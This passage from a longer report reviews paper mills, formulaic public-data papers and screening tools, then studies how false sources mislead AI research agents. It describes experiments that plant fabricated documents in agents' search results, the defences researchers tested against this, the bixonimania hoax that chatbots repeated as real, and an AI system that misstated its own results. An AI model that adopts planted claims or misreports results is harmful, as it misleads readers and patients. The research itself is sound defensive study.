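Estimates of how many papers come from paper mills vary widely. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites estimates that mills produced 2% to 46% of the manuscripts journals received between 2019 and 2021. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of 3% for published papers in biology and medicine.

Richardson and colleagues merged experts' lists of suspected paper mill articles into a set of 32,786. The yearly number of these articles doubled about every 1.5 years, while the whole literature doubles about every 15. The researchers acknowledge that some of the increase in suspected articles may come from more people searching for them.

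Journals have retracted only 8,589 of the 29,956 suspected papers that have an OpenAlex record (28.7%). A literature agent that checks only for retraction would treat the other 71% as ordinary papers.

After buying the open-access publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years, according to Scancar and colleagues. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 11,300 retractions by 2024. Researchers could cite all of these papers before Wiley retracted them.

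### Mass-produced analyses of public data

A paper can be weak even when its data are real. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US survey that recruits about 10,000 people every two years and publishes hundreds of variables about them. Free software can download the data and load it directly into an analysis.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that link a single factor in NHANES to a health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

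The danger of this design is chance. If researchers test 100 irrelevant factors at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about five will look significant. When each result appears in its own paper, readers cannot see how many tests lie behind it. Suchak and colleagues therefore took 28 papers that each linked a factor to depression and treated them as one set of tests. They applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which in simplified form is

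adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) ÷ rank

Here m is the number of tests, and the rank is the position of the p-value when all of them run from smallest to largest. A paper on vitamin D reported p = 0.032, which ranks 23rd of 28:

0.032 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.15

The corrected p-value is well above 0.05, so the finding is no longer significant. The same happened to 15 of the 28 findings. Some of these 15 may still be true. But the correction counts only published tests, so it may be too lenient if researchers ran others and left them out.

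Authors also chose which years of data to use. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, 10 left out some of the available years. Two of them linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although NHANES had the relevant data for 1999–2020. Choosing the years after seeing the results would make chance findings more likely, but it is not clear from the papers whether this happened.

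The increase extends beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers in OpenAlex that mention any of 36 health datasets, and forecast the 2025 counts from the trend between 2014 and 2022. For nine datasets, the actual count was above the forecast's margin of error. Together, these nine had 23,005 papers in 2025, which was 11,577 more than expected and three times their 2022 total. Papers mentioning "genomics", the comparison group, rose 1.4-fold over the same period.

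Titles also became more alike. Among papers that used CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The excess counts papers above a trend, including sound work by researchers with better tools. Even so, the volume is itself a problem. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) mentions reports that such manuscripts overwhelm processes at some journals.

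### Machine-written papers and ordinary AI help

Some software produces entire papers. The AI Scientist, an early system from the company Sakana, proposes experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Rasheed and colleagues describe an independent evaluation in which 5 of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, but the system still produced manuscripts. It presented a standard training technique as new. It also claimed to make training more efficient, although its own results showed that training used more computing resources. Current agents are much better at writing working code, but a paper can still misdescribe its results when the code works.

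Authors sometimes publish a language model's text without reading it. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* quotes the words "certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic" from a paper in an Elsevier journal.

AI help with writing is not evidence of bad science, since a researcher can run a sound trial and then ask a model to correct the English. The signs of an unreliable paper are problems in the research, such as data that the authors cannot supply, an image that also appears in an unrelated paper, a DNA sequence that does not match the gene named, or one significant result picked from many unreported tests. All of these problems can occur without a language model.

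The largest study of how language models change scientific output, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), supports this distinction. It examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. It dated each author's adoption of a language model from their first abstract that resembled machine-written text, then compared their output with that of similar authors who had not adopted one. Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

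The increase was largest, up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and smallest, 24% to 46%, for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests much of the increase comes from removing a language barrier. The size of the effect is uncertain because prolific authors have more abstracts in which the software can detect the use of a model, and the researchers acknowledge that productivity may influence the adoption date.

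They also found that polished prose has become a poor guide to quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. These results compare papers within each group, so they do not show that AI help makes research worse.

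### Odd phrases and recycled templates

The Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for "tortured phrases", which are substitutes for standard terms, such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". They typically appear when someone runs copied text through paraphrasing software to hide the copying. A flagged phrase is easy to verify because anyone can read it. Richardson and colleagues found 183 conferences of the engineering society IEEE with more such papers than chance would explain. At least seven conference series had this excess every year for three years or more.

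They used the screener's hits as data without measuring what share were bad papers, so the screener's accuracy remains unknown. More bad papers now escape it, because a language model can reword copied text in fluent English without leaving the odd phrases it detects.

Scancar and colleagues trained a text classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. In two tests on other papers, it identified 87% of the mill papers. It correctly classified 96% of the genuine papers in the first test and 99% in the second. It also flagged 72% of 873 papers that other researchers had reported for wrong DNA sequences or cell lines, although that information was not in its input.

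They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers of mostly unknown status, and it flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The number of false alarms depends on the classifier's specificity, which is the share of genuine papers that it clears:

share flagged = (share from mills × 0.87) + (share genuine × (1 − specificity))

At a flagged share of 9.87%, small changes in specificity change the solution greatly. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

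| Specificity | Implied share of papers from mills | Share of flags that are false | Genuine papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (second test) | 10.3% | 9% | about 24,000 |
| 96% (first test) | 7.1% | 38% | about 98,000 |
| 93% (hypothetical) | 3.6% | 68% | about 179,000 |

The hypothetical case is plausible because the genuine papers in both tests came mainly from Nordic or Taiwanese institutions or from four leading journals, and the classifier may well misclassify more genuine papers from ordinary journals elsewhere. A specificity of 93% would also bring the result close to the earlier estimate of 3% for biology and medicine.

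The classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. It might be responding partly to the style or favourite topics of Chinese researchers. Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that 90% of the mill papers it missed had Chinese first authors. But Chinese first authors wrote 47% of all the test papers and probably few of the genuine ones, so they must have written roughly 90% of the mill papers, and a classifier that missed mill papers at random would give the same figure. Only a test on honest Chinese papers from ordinary journals could settle this.

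### Reused and altered images

Paper mills save work by reusing images of cells and tissue. Richardson and colleagues mapped PubPeer reports of shared images and found 2,213 articles linked by 4,188 cases of duplication. Within each cluster of linked articles, the articles tended to come from the same years and publishers, as they would if a mill placed them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34% of the articles.

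People found these duplicates by eye, and visual inspection also works on papers nobody had suspected. Richardson and colleagues cite an examination of more than 20,000 articles from 1995 to 2014, of which 3.8% contained improperly duplicated images. At least half of those cases suggested deliberate manipulation.

AI models that read images could cover more papers, but *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they were still unreliable. Its benchmark has 4,054 questions, most about images the researchers altered themselves and 152 about real cases from 41 retracted papers. The best of 16 models, GPT-5, scored 56% on an index that rewards even performance across tasks.

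In the real cases that involved a single image, GPT-5 named the type of manipulation correctly 44% of the time, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did so 50% of the time. Models also had trouble with disguised copies. When the researchers applied one alteration to a copied image, such as a rotation, GPT-5's score for identifying it was 38%, and with three alterations it was 17%.

*THEMIS* also tests whether models can detect text that doesn't match a figure. For 150 figures, the researchers changed a number or reversed a trend in the caption or a related sentence. GPT-5 identified the kind of mismatch 61% of the time but scored 27% for locating the wrong passage and correcting it.

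The newest models in the benchmark date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Even a higher score would not show how many genuine figures a model would wrongly flag in practice, because three-quarters of the samples the researchers prepared were forged, and the share in real journals is far lower.

### Detectors of AI-written text

These detectors rely on word frequencies, because language models use some words more often than people do. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used word frequencies to estimate the share of AI-modified text in 1.1 million papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. The estimated share reached 22% in computer science and at most 9% in mathematics and the Nature journals. Estimating a share for a whole field is easier than judging one paper, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

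Kusumegi and colleagues classified individual abstracts. They report that their detector uses only the abstract, cannot identify which co-author used a language model, and almost certainly misses heavily edited text. They trained it on abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5, and newer models write differently.

Even a perfect detector would be a poor test of reliability. Suppose that 22% of papers contain AI-written text, that 2% of papers are fabricated, and that fabricated papers contain such text twice as often as papers in general, or 44% of the time. The chance that a paper with AI-written text is fabricated would then be

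0.02 × 0.44 ÷ 0.22 = 4%

The detector would be right about the writing every time, yet 96% of the papers it flagged would not be fabricated.

### Patterns in the citation graph

Structural screening ignores a paper's content and looks for unusual patterns among the nodes and edges around it. Šamárek and Martinek tested whether it could identify 167 journals that Scopus or the Directory of Open Access Journals had removed from their lists. They measured each signal by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen removed journal scores higher than a randomly chosen other journal. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

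Citation counts and output did no better than chance (AUCs of 0.46 to 0.48) at distinguishing the removed journals from journals of similar size that were still on the lists. They reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86 when the removed journals were compared with random others, but many of those were obscure, while the removed journals had been prominent enough to be listed.

The breadth of a journal's subjects was the only robust signal left, with an AUC of 0.70. This fits the hazelnut article, but many respectable journals are broad too. The researchers had expected self-citation to be the main warning sign, but the removed journals cited themselves less than the others did.

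The method is even less informative about single papers. Of the 35,411 works in the researchers' university graph, 30 had been retracted, and none of four measures, including citation counts, clearly separated these from the rest. With only 30 cases, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Šamárek and Martinek present their output as a ranked list for people to examine and do not classify anything as fraudulent.

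Graph methods may be more useful for resisting manipulation than for detecting it. When researchers added 1,250 fictitious citations to one journal, its citation-based score rose 84-fold, while its score based on PageRank, which gives less weight to citations from little-cited sources, rose only 8.5-fold. But a simulated attack with many fictitious journals still moved the journal from 172nd place to 12th.

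### What is still untested, and what false alarms cost

The phrase screener, the cancer classifier and the AI-text detectors have all run on large numbers of papers whose status nobody knew, which does not test their accuracy. Scancar and colleagues did not investigate a sample of the papers their classifier flagged, and the tests of image models and graph signals used forgeries, retracted papers or removed journals whose status the researchers already knew. A proper test would draw flagged and unflagged papers at random from one field and have experts examine the raw data without knowing which papers had been flagged.

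Until then, a flag is a reason to look more closely at a paper. Three journals from a major publisher are trying out the cancer classifier on submissions. Their editors never reject a manuscript on the classifier's result alone. The journals do not tell authors about a flag, so that paper mills cannot learn to evade detection, but this also prevents honest authors from explaining.

Blanket rules avoid singling anyone out but affect more people. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers announced they would no longer consider studies that rely on NHANES alone. This rule stops formulaic papers but also excludes careful studies that need no other data. A penalty for AI-written text would most affect researchers who write in a second language, since they appear to benefit most from AI tools.

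Richardson and colleagues note that critics have dismissed some people who report suspect papers as vigilantes, and that others have received legal threats. Evidence that outsiders can check, such as a duplicated image, protects those who report papers better than a classifier's score does.

If a literature agent used such a score as a filter, neither the excluded researchers nor the review's readers would see its mistakes. Dropping every paper that the cancer classifier flags, for example, would exclude more than a third of China's cancer research. Showing the flag and the reason for it beside the citation instead would let readers check it.

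## How a false source passes through a literature agent into its report

Screening misses some unreliable papers, so a literature agent will sometimes retrieve one. If the agent reports the paper's claim accurately and cites it correctly, a reader who opens every link will find nothing wrong. The only remaining safeguard is the agent's judgement of whether to believe the paper.

Researchers have tested that judgement by planting false documents among agents' search results. A Swedish researcher has also tested chatbots on the open web by inventing a disease.

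### An experiment with planted documents

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often agents accept a false conclusion that looks credible. They chose one false conclusion for each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, which each call for a long, sourced report. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. Its false conclusion is that a new feature of the simulation program Gaussian solves the problem, but no such feature exists.

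The researchers checked all 100 conclusions by hand. They counted a conclusion as false only if an authoritative source contradicted it or a complete official record showed that the thing it described did not exist. A web search that found nothing was not enough.

They then prepared 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions. Documents for the same task support the same conclusion but differ in the standing of their apparent publisher (high, medium or low) and in their form (scientific paper, news article, blog or social media post). The researchers added the documents to the search results that the agents received, changed nothing else, and did not publish any of the material. The documents contain no hidden commands to the agent, so the experiment tests how an agent judges content, not whether it resists hijacking.

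Two of the systems were open-source frameworks, programs that organise planning, searching and writing around a language model. DeerFlow has a planner, a researcher and a reporter that work in sequence, and the reporter receives the documents the researcher retrieved. WebThinker splits the question into narrower ones, compresses what it reads into a memory, and drafts and edits the report section by section. Zhu and colleagues ran each framework with three language models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, for a total of six combinations. They also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial system.

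Their measure is the false-conclusion adoption rate:

reports that endorse the planted conclusion ÷ all completed reports

A report that only mentions, quotes or refutes the conclusion does not count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a random sample of 300.

### What one document does

Without planted documents, none of the six combinations adopted any of the false conclusions. With one planted document, they adopted its conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average, which shows that the document caused the adoption. Agents may still make other mistakes unaided, since the 0% covers only the planted conclusions, which are so specific that an agent would hardly reach one by chance.

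The planted documents looked like papers from prestigious institutions, with up to three per task, except in tests that varied one of these features. The table gives averages over the six combinations.

| What the researchers varied | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Number of documents | None 0%, one 54.7%, two 59.5%, three 61.0%, four 60.3%, five 58.3% |
| Form | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
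| Standing of the publisher | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Place in the search results | Beginning 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, end 64.5% |
| Time of arrival | Start of research 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

The effect of a source's form is the most worrying result for literature agents. In all six combinations, papers had the highest adoption rate and posts the lowest, and this gap was larger than the gap between publishers of high and low standing. An agent that searches only scholarly databases avoids posts and blogs, but it then reads only papers, the most persuasive form.

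Language models without a research framework have a similar weakness. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which put 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. The models' safeguards could not reliably distinguish fabricated medical claims from true ones when the claims were written in familiar clinical language.

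Search rank had little effect, but each search returned only about ten results, few enough for an agent to read them all. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a paper ranked 80th. Citation counts and other graph data can still determine whether a false paper appears in the results at all.

Timing mattered most. The cleanest comparison is between the start of research and the moment before writing, because in both cases the researchers put the documents directly into a list of results. In the middle condition, a document appeared only if it matched one of the agent's later searches, so some agents may never have received it.

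WebThinker's results suggest that false conclusions are less dangerous when they arrive early because later research can displace them. WebThinker adopted 27.7% of the conclusions that arrived at the start, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. When conclusions arrived just before writing, WebThinker adopted 87.7% and DeerFlow 83.3%. WebThinker's early advantage therefore seems to come from the research it does afterwards, not from better judgement when it writes. An agent that looks for a missing reference while drafting its review would be at greater risk.

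### Finding the document and believing it

An agent can avoid a false conclusion because it never retrieves the document or because it retrieves the document and does not accept it. Zhu and colleagues separated the two. In every combination,

adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent retrieved a planted document × share of those where it adopted the conclusion

For WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro, this is 0.72 × 0.764 = 0.55.

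| Framework and model | Retrieved a planted document | Adopted the conclusion after retrieving it | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

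In WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro often failed to find the planted documents, and only for that reason does it look fairly safe. When it did find one, it adopted its conclusion three times out of four. Qwen3.5-397B found nearly all of the planted documents and resisted about half.

DeepSeek-V4 Pro scores highest of the three models on a general index of ability, yet it had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker. With only 100 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The difference between the two frameworks was statistically significant only for Intern-S1-Pro.

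Gemini Deep Research adopted the planted conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document, 54% when given three and 50% to 56% when given four or five. It was more sensitive to the publisher's standing than the open systems were, with rates of 54% for high standing, 46% for medium and 8% for low. The researchers could not change its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. An agent may have good reason to trust a file from its user more than a search result, so these rates are not directly comparable with the others.

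### Why 54.7% is not a real-world rate

Zhu and colleagues made sure that the agents could retrieve a false document on exactly the right subject. They did not measure how often that happens in practice, which also affects a user's risk. If it happened for one question in 50, and agents then behaved as they did in the experiment, about 1.1% of reports would adopt a false conclusion (0.02 × 0.547).

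The planted documents are also more useful to an agent than most unreliable papers, because each one directly answers the question. An agent might use a typical paper-mill article for only a single sentence. However, an agent that checked its sources diligently would have a better chance of catching the planted documents, because a search could expose every planted conclusion but usually not a paper mill's invented data.

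The tasks cover research questions in general, not only scholarly literature reviews. The models are from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Where the doubt gets lost

The high adoption rates are puzzling because the models that ran the agents had already identified the planted documents as misleading. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave each document on its own to five language models with web search and asked whether its claims were real or misleading. All five judged every document in the final set misleading. Three of these models later ran the agents. One of them, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, adopted the documents' conclusions in 60% to 65% of reports.

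The verdict was unanimous partly because of the method. If any model accepted a document as real, the researchers revised it and tested it again, and they kept only documents that all five rejected. The result is therefore not a detection rate, and because the filter ran only on planted documents, it doesn't show how often the same models would reject a genuine paper. It does show that the models could recognise these particular documents as false, and that the agents built on them often failed to use this ability.

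Zhu and colleagues did not observe when an agent stopped treating a false source as doubtful, but their results and other studies suggest several points at which this could happen. In the verification test, a model judges whether a document is true. During a search, an agent judges whether a document helps to answer the user. A planted document meets the second criterion very well, so the agent has a reason to keep it before anything prompts a check.

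The next risk arises when the agent takes notes. It might reduce a planted paper to "Gaussian now handles unknown orientation automatically", leaving out anything that could make a reader suspicious, such as the unfamiliar publisher or the lack of evidence. In the WebThinker runs that Zhu and colleagues inspected, the agent stored misleading evidence early and reused it when writing. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined the intermediate steps of six deep research agents and also found that errors in planning and summarising spread to later steps. None of the six was reliably robust, though the researchers had picked 100 tasks on which errors were especially likely.

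An agent can also stop too soon. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 tasks whose answers no single genuine document states. In one, the agent has to name the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It can work out the answer by combining a vendor list, certificate dates and delivery records, or from a separate set of payment and gate records. *DRNOISE* kept all the genuine records and added one ordinary-looking trade review that names the wrong supplier.

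| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The agents could solve most of these tasks without the false document, so lack of ability does not explain their failures. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 13% without it, too few to judge how well the model resists being misled. In a different agent framework, MiroFlow, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 70% to 22% when the false document was added.

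GPT-5.4 made an average of 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it, although it was allowed up to 100 steps. It retrieved a complete set of the records needed for an answer in 45 tasks without the document and in 16 with it. In all 68 tasks where it switched to the false answer, it had retrieved at least one genuine record, but it had retrieved a complete set in only 10.

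The researchers express the risk as a sum of two cases:

chance of adopting the false answer = (1 − r) × a + r × b

Let r be the chance that the agent finds evidence refuting the answer before it stops, a the chance that it adopts the answer without such evidence, and b the chance that it adopts the answer despite having the evidence. If r were 0.4, a were 0.95 and b were 0.3, the risk would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69. These values are illustrative, because the study did not estimate them.

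A larger search budget does not raise r if the agent chooses to stop. Suppose that refuting the answer takes m further steps, each of which succeeds, and that after seeing the false document the agent stops before each step with probability s. If it always adopts the false answer when it stops early and never does otherwise, the risk is

1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and three steps, this is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, whether the agent's limit is 10 searches or 100.

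Some agents had the refuting evidence and still gave the wrong answer. In the supplier case, GPT-5.4 had already received records that ruled out the wrong supplier and identified the right one. This was one of three runs that the researchers examined closely, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, without having to search, it solved all 100 tasks, or 91 when the records included the false document. The model can usually reconcile the evidence when it has the full set, so much of the damage happens while it is gathering evidence.

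A literature agent often finds an answer stated plainly in one abstract, while checking that answer requires combining results from several papers. In *DRNOISE*, replacing one set of indirect records with a genuine report that stated the right answer raised the number of tasks GPT-5.4 answered correctly from 12 to 63 out of 100. A false paper is therefore likely to do the most harm where no good review of the subject exists.

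The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the claim, the citation, the source passage and the source's reliability together. An agent could therefore score well on citation accuracy even if the papers it cites are false.

### Defences inside the agent's workflow

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first adds instructions to the user's question before research begins. The agent is to treat what it retrieves as unverified, base important claims on a primary source or on independent reliable sources, and qualify or omit weakly supported claims. The second adds an agent that searches for evidence on each important claim in the finished report, then keeps, corrects, qualifies or removes the claim.

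| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–76% | 76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% | 57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% | 58% |
| Both | 15–62% | 62% |

Both defences helped every model, and combining them worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination did worse than either defence alone. The gap of four or five reports out of 100 could be due to chance, but the second defence added no benefit. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the checking agent, which searched the same mixture of genuine and false material, retrieved the planted documents again and took them as confirmation.

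The adoption rate also does not count true claims that a defence removes. A checker that deleted every unusual finding would score very well on this measure but produce a poor review.

More specific instructions work better if their writer knows what the false source looks like. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of tasks GPT-5.4 got right from 12 to 28. Two instructions that also told it to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the number to 67 and 64. The researchers point out that these two instructions were written with this kind of false document in mind, so the scores show what GPT-5.4 can do under guidance, not how well a general defence would work.

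Trusting the right kinds of publisher gave limited protection in the same study. Of the tasks it had solved, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer in 54% when the false claim came from a hesitant, anonymous forum post, 84% when it came from a trade review, and 83% when it came from an official audit report. An agent that discounted forum posts would therefore still be exposed to false claims in trade reviews and audit reports.

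Scoring sources by credibility also becomes less effective as false material accumulates. *ReliableRAG* (2026) compared methods for answering questions from retrieved documents. Two existing methods, CrAM and Exclusion, lost much of their accuracy as the share of misleading documents rose. The study's own method, which judges individual facts within documents, had fairly stable accuracy on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The researchers suggest this is because it keeps correct facts from low-credibility documents while leaving out the false ones.

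Another approach tries to stop the agent from settling on a conclusion too early. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, added a control layer to an open-source research agent. The layer records sources, claims, plans and drafts as a graph, so that it can trace which parts of the report depend on which claim. Before the agent accepts a claim, a language model estimates three quantities between 0 and 1: how far the claim would narrow the possible answers, how much conflicting information it would push aside, and how much work would be needed to undo it. Their average is the claim's irreversibility. In one version of the rule, the agent may accept the claim only if

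irreversibility × (1 − chance that later research would expose an error) < 0.35

A claim with estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 has an average of 0.8. If later research has a 50% chance of exposing an error, the result is 0.40 and the layer blocks the claim. If the chance is 70%, the result is 0.24 and the agent may go ahead. If strong evidence against an accepted claim appears later, the layer withdraws the claim and marks the plans and drafts that depended on it, but keeps findings with independent support.

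Abaskohi and colleagues planted supporting, contradictory or distracting evidence at the start of a GPT-4o agent's research. When they added a layer to the agent, the share of runs in which it avoided adopting the planted position without independent support rose by an average of 29.5 percentage points. The gain was largest for contradictory evidence, where the share rose from 38.2% to 76.0%. The layer increased running time by 14% and the amount of text processed by about 5%.

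The result is promising, but the study tried a few settings and reported the best one, and it did not check whether the model's estimates of irreversibility were accurate. It also planted evidence only at the start, so the layer's performance is unknown when a false document arrives just before writing, the condition that Zhu and colleagues found most dangerous.

All these defences except source scoring depend on other evidence that contradicts the false claim or fails to confirm it. They should work better for a question that many independent groups have studied than for a new or obscure one, where a false paper may be the only source.

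### The invented disease

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink, and published material about it online. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. Chris Stokel-Walker first reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarizes his main findings.

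| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The first blog post about bixonimania appears on Medium |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe the condition as real |
| Late April and 6 May 2024 | Two preprints appear on Preprints.org |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article presents bixonimania as a real condition |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
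| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

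Osmanovic Thunström stresses the role of training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The dates suggest that live search was more important at first, because the chatbots answered within weeks of the first blog post, while developers usually need months to collect text and to train and release a model. If so, the chatbots behaved much like the agents in the planted-document experiments, which found a page that matched the question and repeated its claim.

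The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), contains many clues that it is a joke. Its authors do not exist, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". Its full text describes the participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, for its work in "advanced trickery". Three of its nine references name the disease in their titles, and two of these are dated 2023, the year before Osmanovic Thunström invented it.

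The abstract contains none of these clues, so an agent that reads only abstracts would miss the plain statements that the study is made up. A specialist would still notice errors in the abstract at once. It refers to skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI, and it gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red.

### How the disease reached a journal

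Three dermatologists in India, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), cited the second preprint in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in the journal *Cureus*. They examined 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes, and found that those with more severe darkening spent more time at screens. In discussing this finding, they wrote, "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure".

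An automatic check of the reference would have found nothing wrong, because the preprint existed under the cited title and author names, the link worked, and the preprint did make the claim. Reading its methods section would have revealed the problem.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made chatbots more confident that the disease was real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same chatbots' answers to the same questions before and after November 2024, and she does not report such a comparison.

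The article also shows how Zhu and colleagues' instruction could fail. An agent that searched for bixonimania at the end of 2024 could have found blog posts, two preprints and a peer-reviewed study of 250 patients. The claim in all of them came from one research team, so counting them as independent sources would have misled the agent. It could have discovered the shared origin by following the study's reference and reading the preprint it cited.

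The journal took 16 months to retract the article. According to *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editors lost confidence in the article because it had three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The dermatologists disagreed with the decision. The editors did not dispute the patient data in the notice. Preprints.org acted three days after *Nature*'s report and described the preprint's content as fabricated.

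Several chatbots gave corrected answers after the report, but they had not necessarily become better at checking sources. Most web pages about bixonimania now explain that it is a hoax, so a chatbot that repeats its search results will give the right answer.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Zhu and colleagues can show that the false document caused the false conclusion, because agents given the same tasks without it never reached that conclusion. They can also change one factor at a time, such as whether the document is a paper or a post, or whether it arrives early or late. *DRNOISE* also compares each model's results with its own earlier successes, so it can show that an agent abandoned an answer it was able to find. Neither experiment can show how often agents normally meet such documents, because the researchers set how often they appeared.

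In the bixonimania case, by contrast, Osmanovic Thunström posted her material online rather than inserting it into search results, and chatbots and working scientists found it without help. The case therefore shows that a false source can travel this route in the real world, and that a correct reference in a peer-reviewed article can carry it further. The two false preprints were far easier to recognize as false than a paper-mill product.

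However, it is one case without a control, and the hoax would probably not have reached *Nature* if every chatbot had ignored it. The chatbots were answering short medical questions rather than writing cited reviews, and their developers have since replaced the models of 2024. The case also does not measure harm. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* lists it as an AI incident, but this software-written entry identifies no patient who acted on the advice.

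Estimating the real-world rate would require a different design. Researchers could collect questions that people actually ask literature agents, run the agents on ordinary databases with nothing planted, and have specialists examine every source that supports a main conclusion. Such a study would be expensive, and for some papers even the specialists could not tell whether the data were genuine. Retracted papers would be easier to check because journals have already identified them as unreliable.

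## What contaminated literature does to models trained on it

If a literature agent relies on a false paper, its reader can open the link and check the source. Training a language model on that paper loses the link, and the model may later repeat the paper's claim as if it were common knowledge.

Researchers make three claims about how contaminated literature affects models trained on it. Experiments support the first, that models learn specific false statements from their training corpus. The second is that models degrade when they train on text written by other models, which happens mainly under conditions that developers can avoid. The third is that errors grow as AI-written work returns to the literature, but nobody has measured this.

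### A scanning error that became a scientific term

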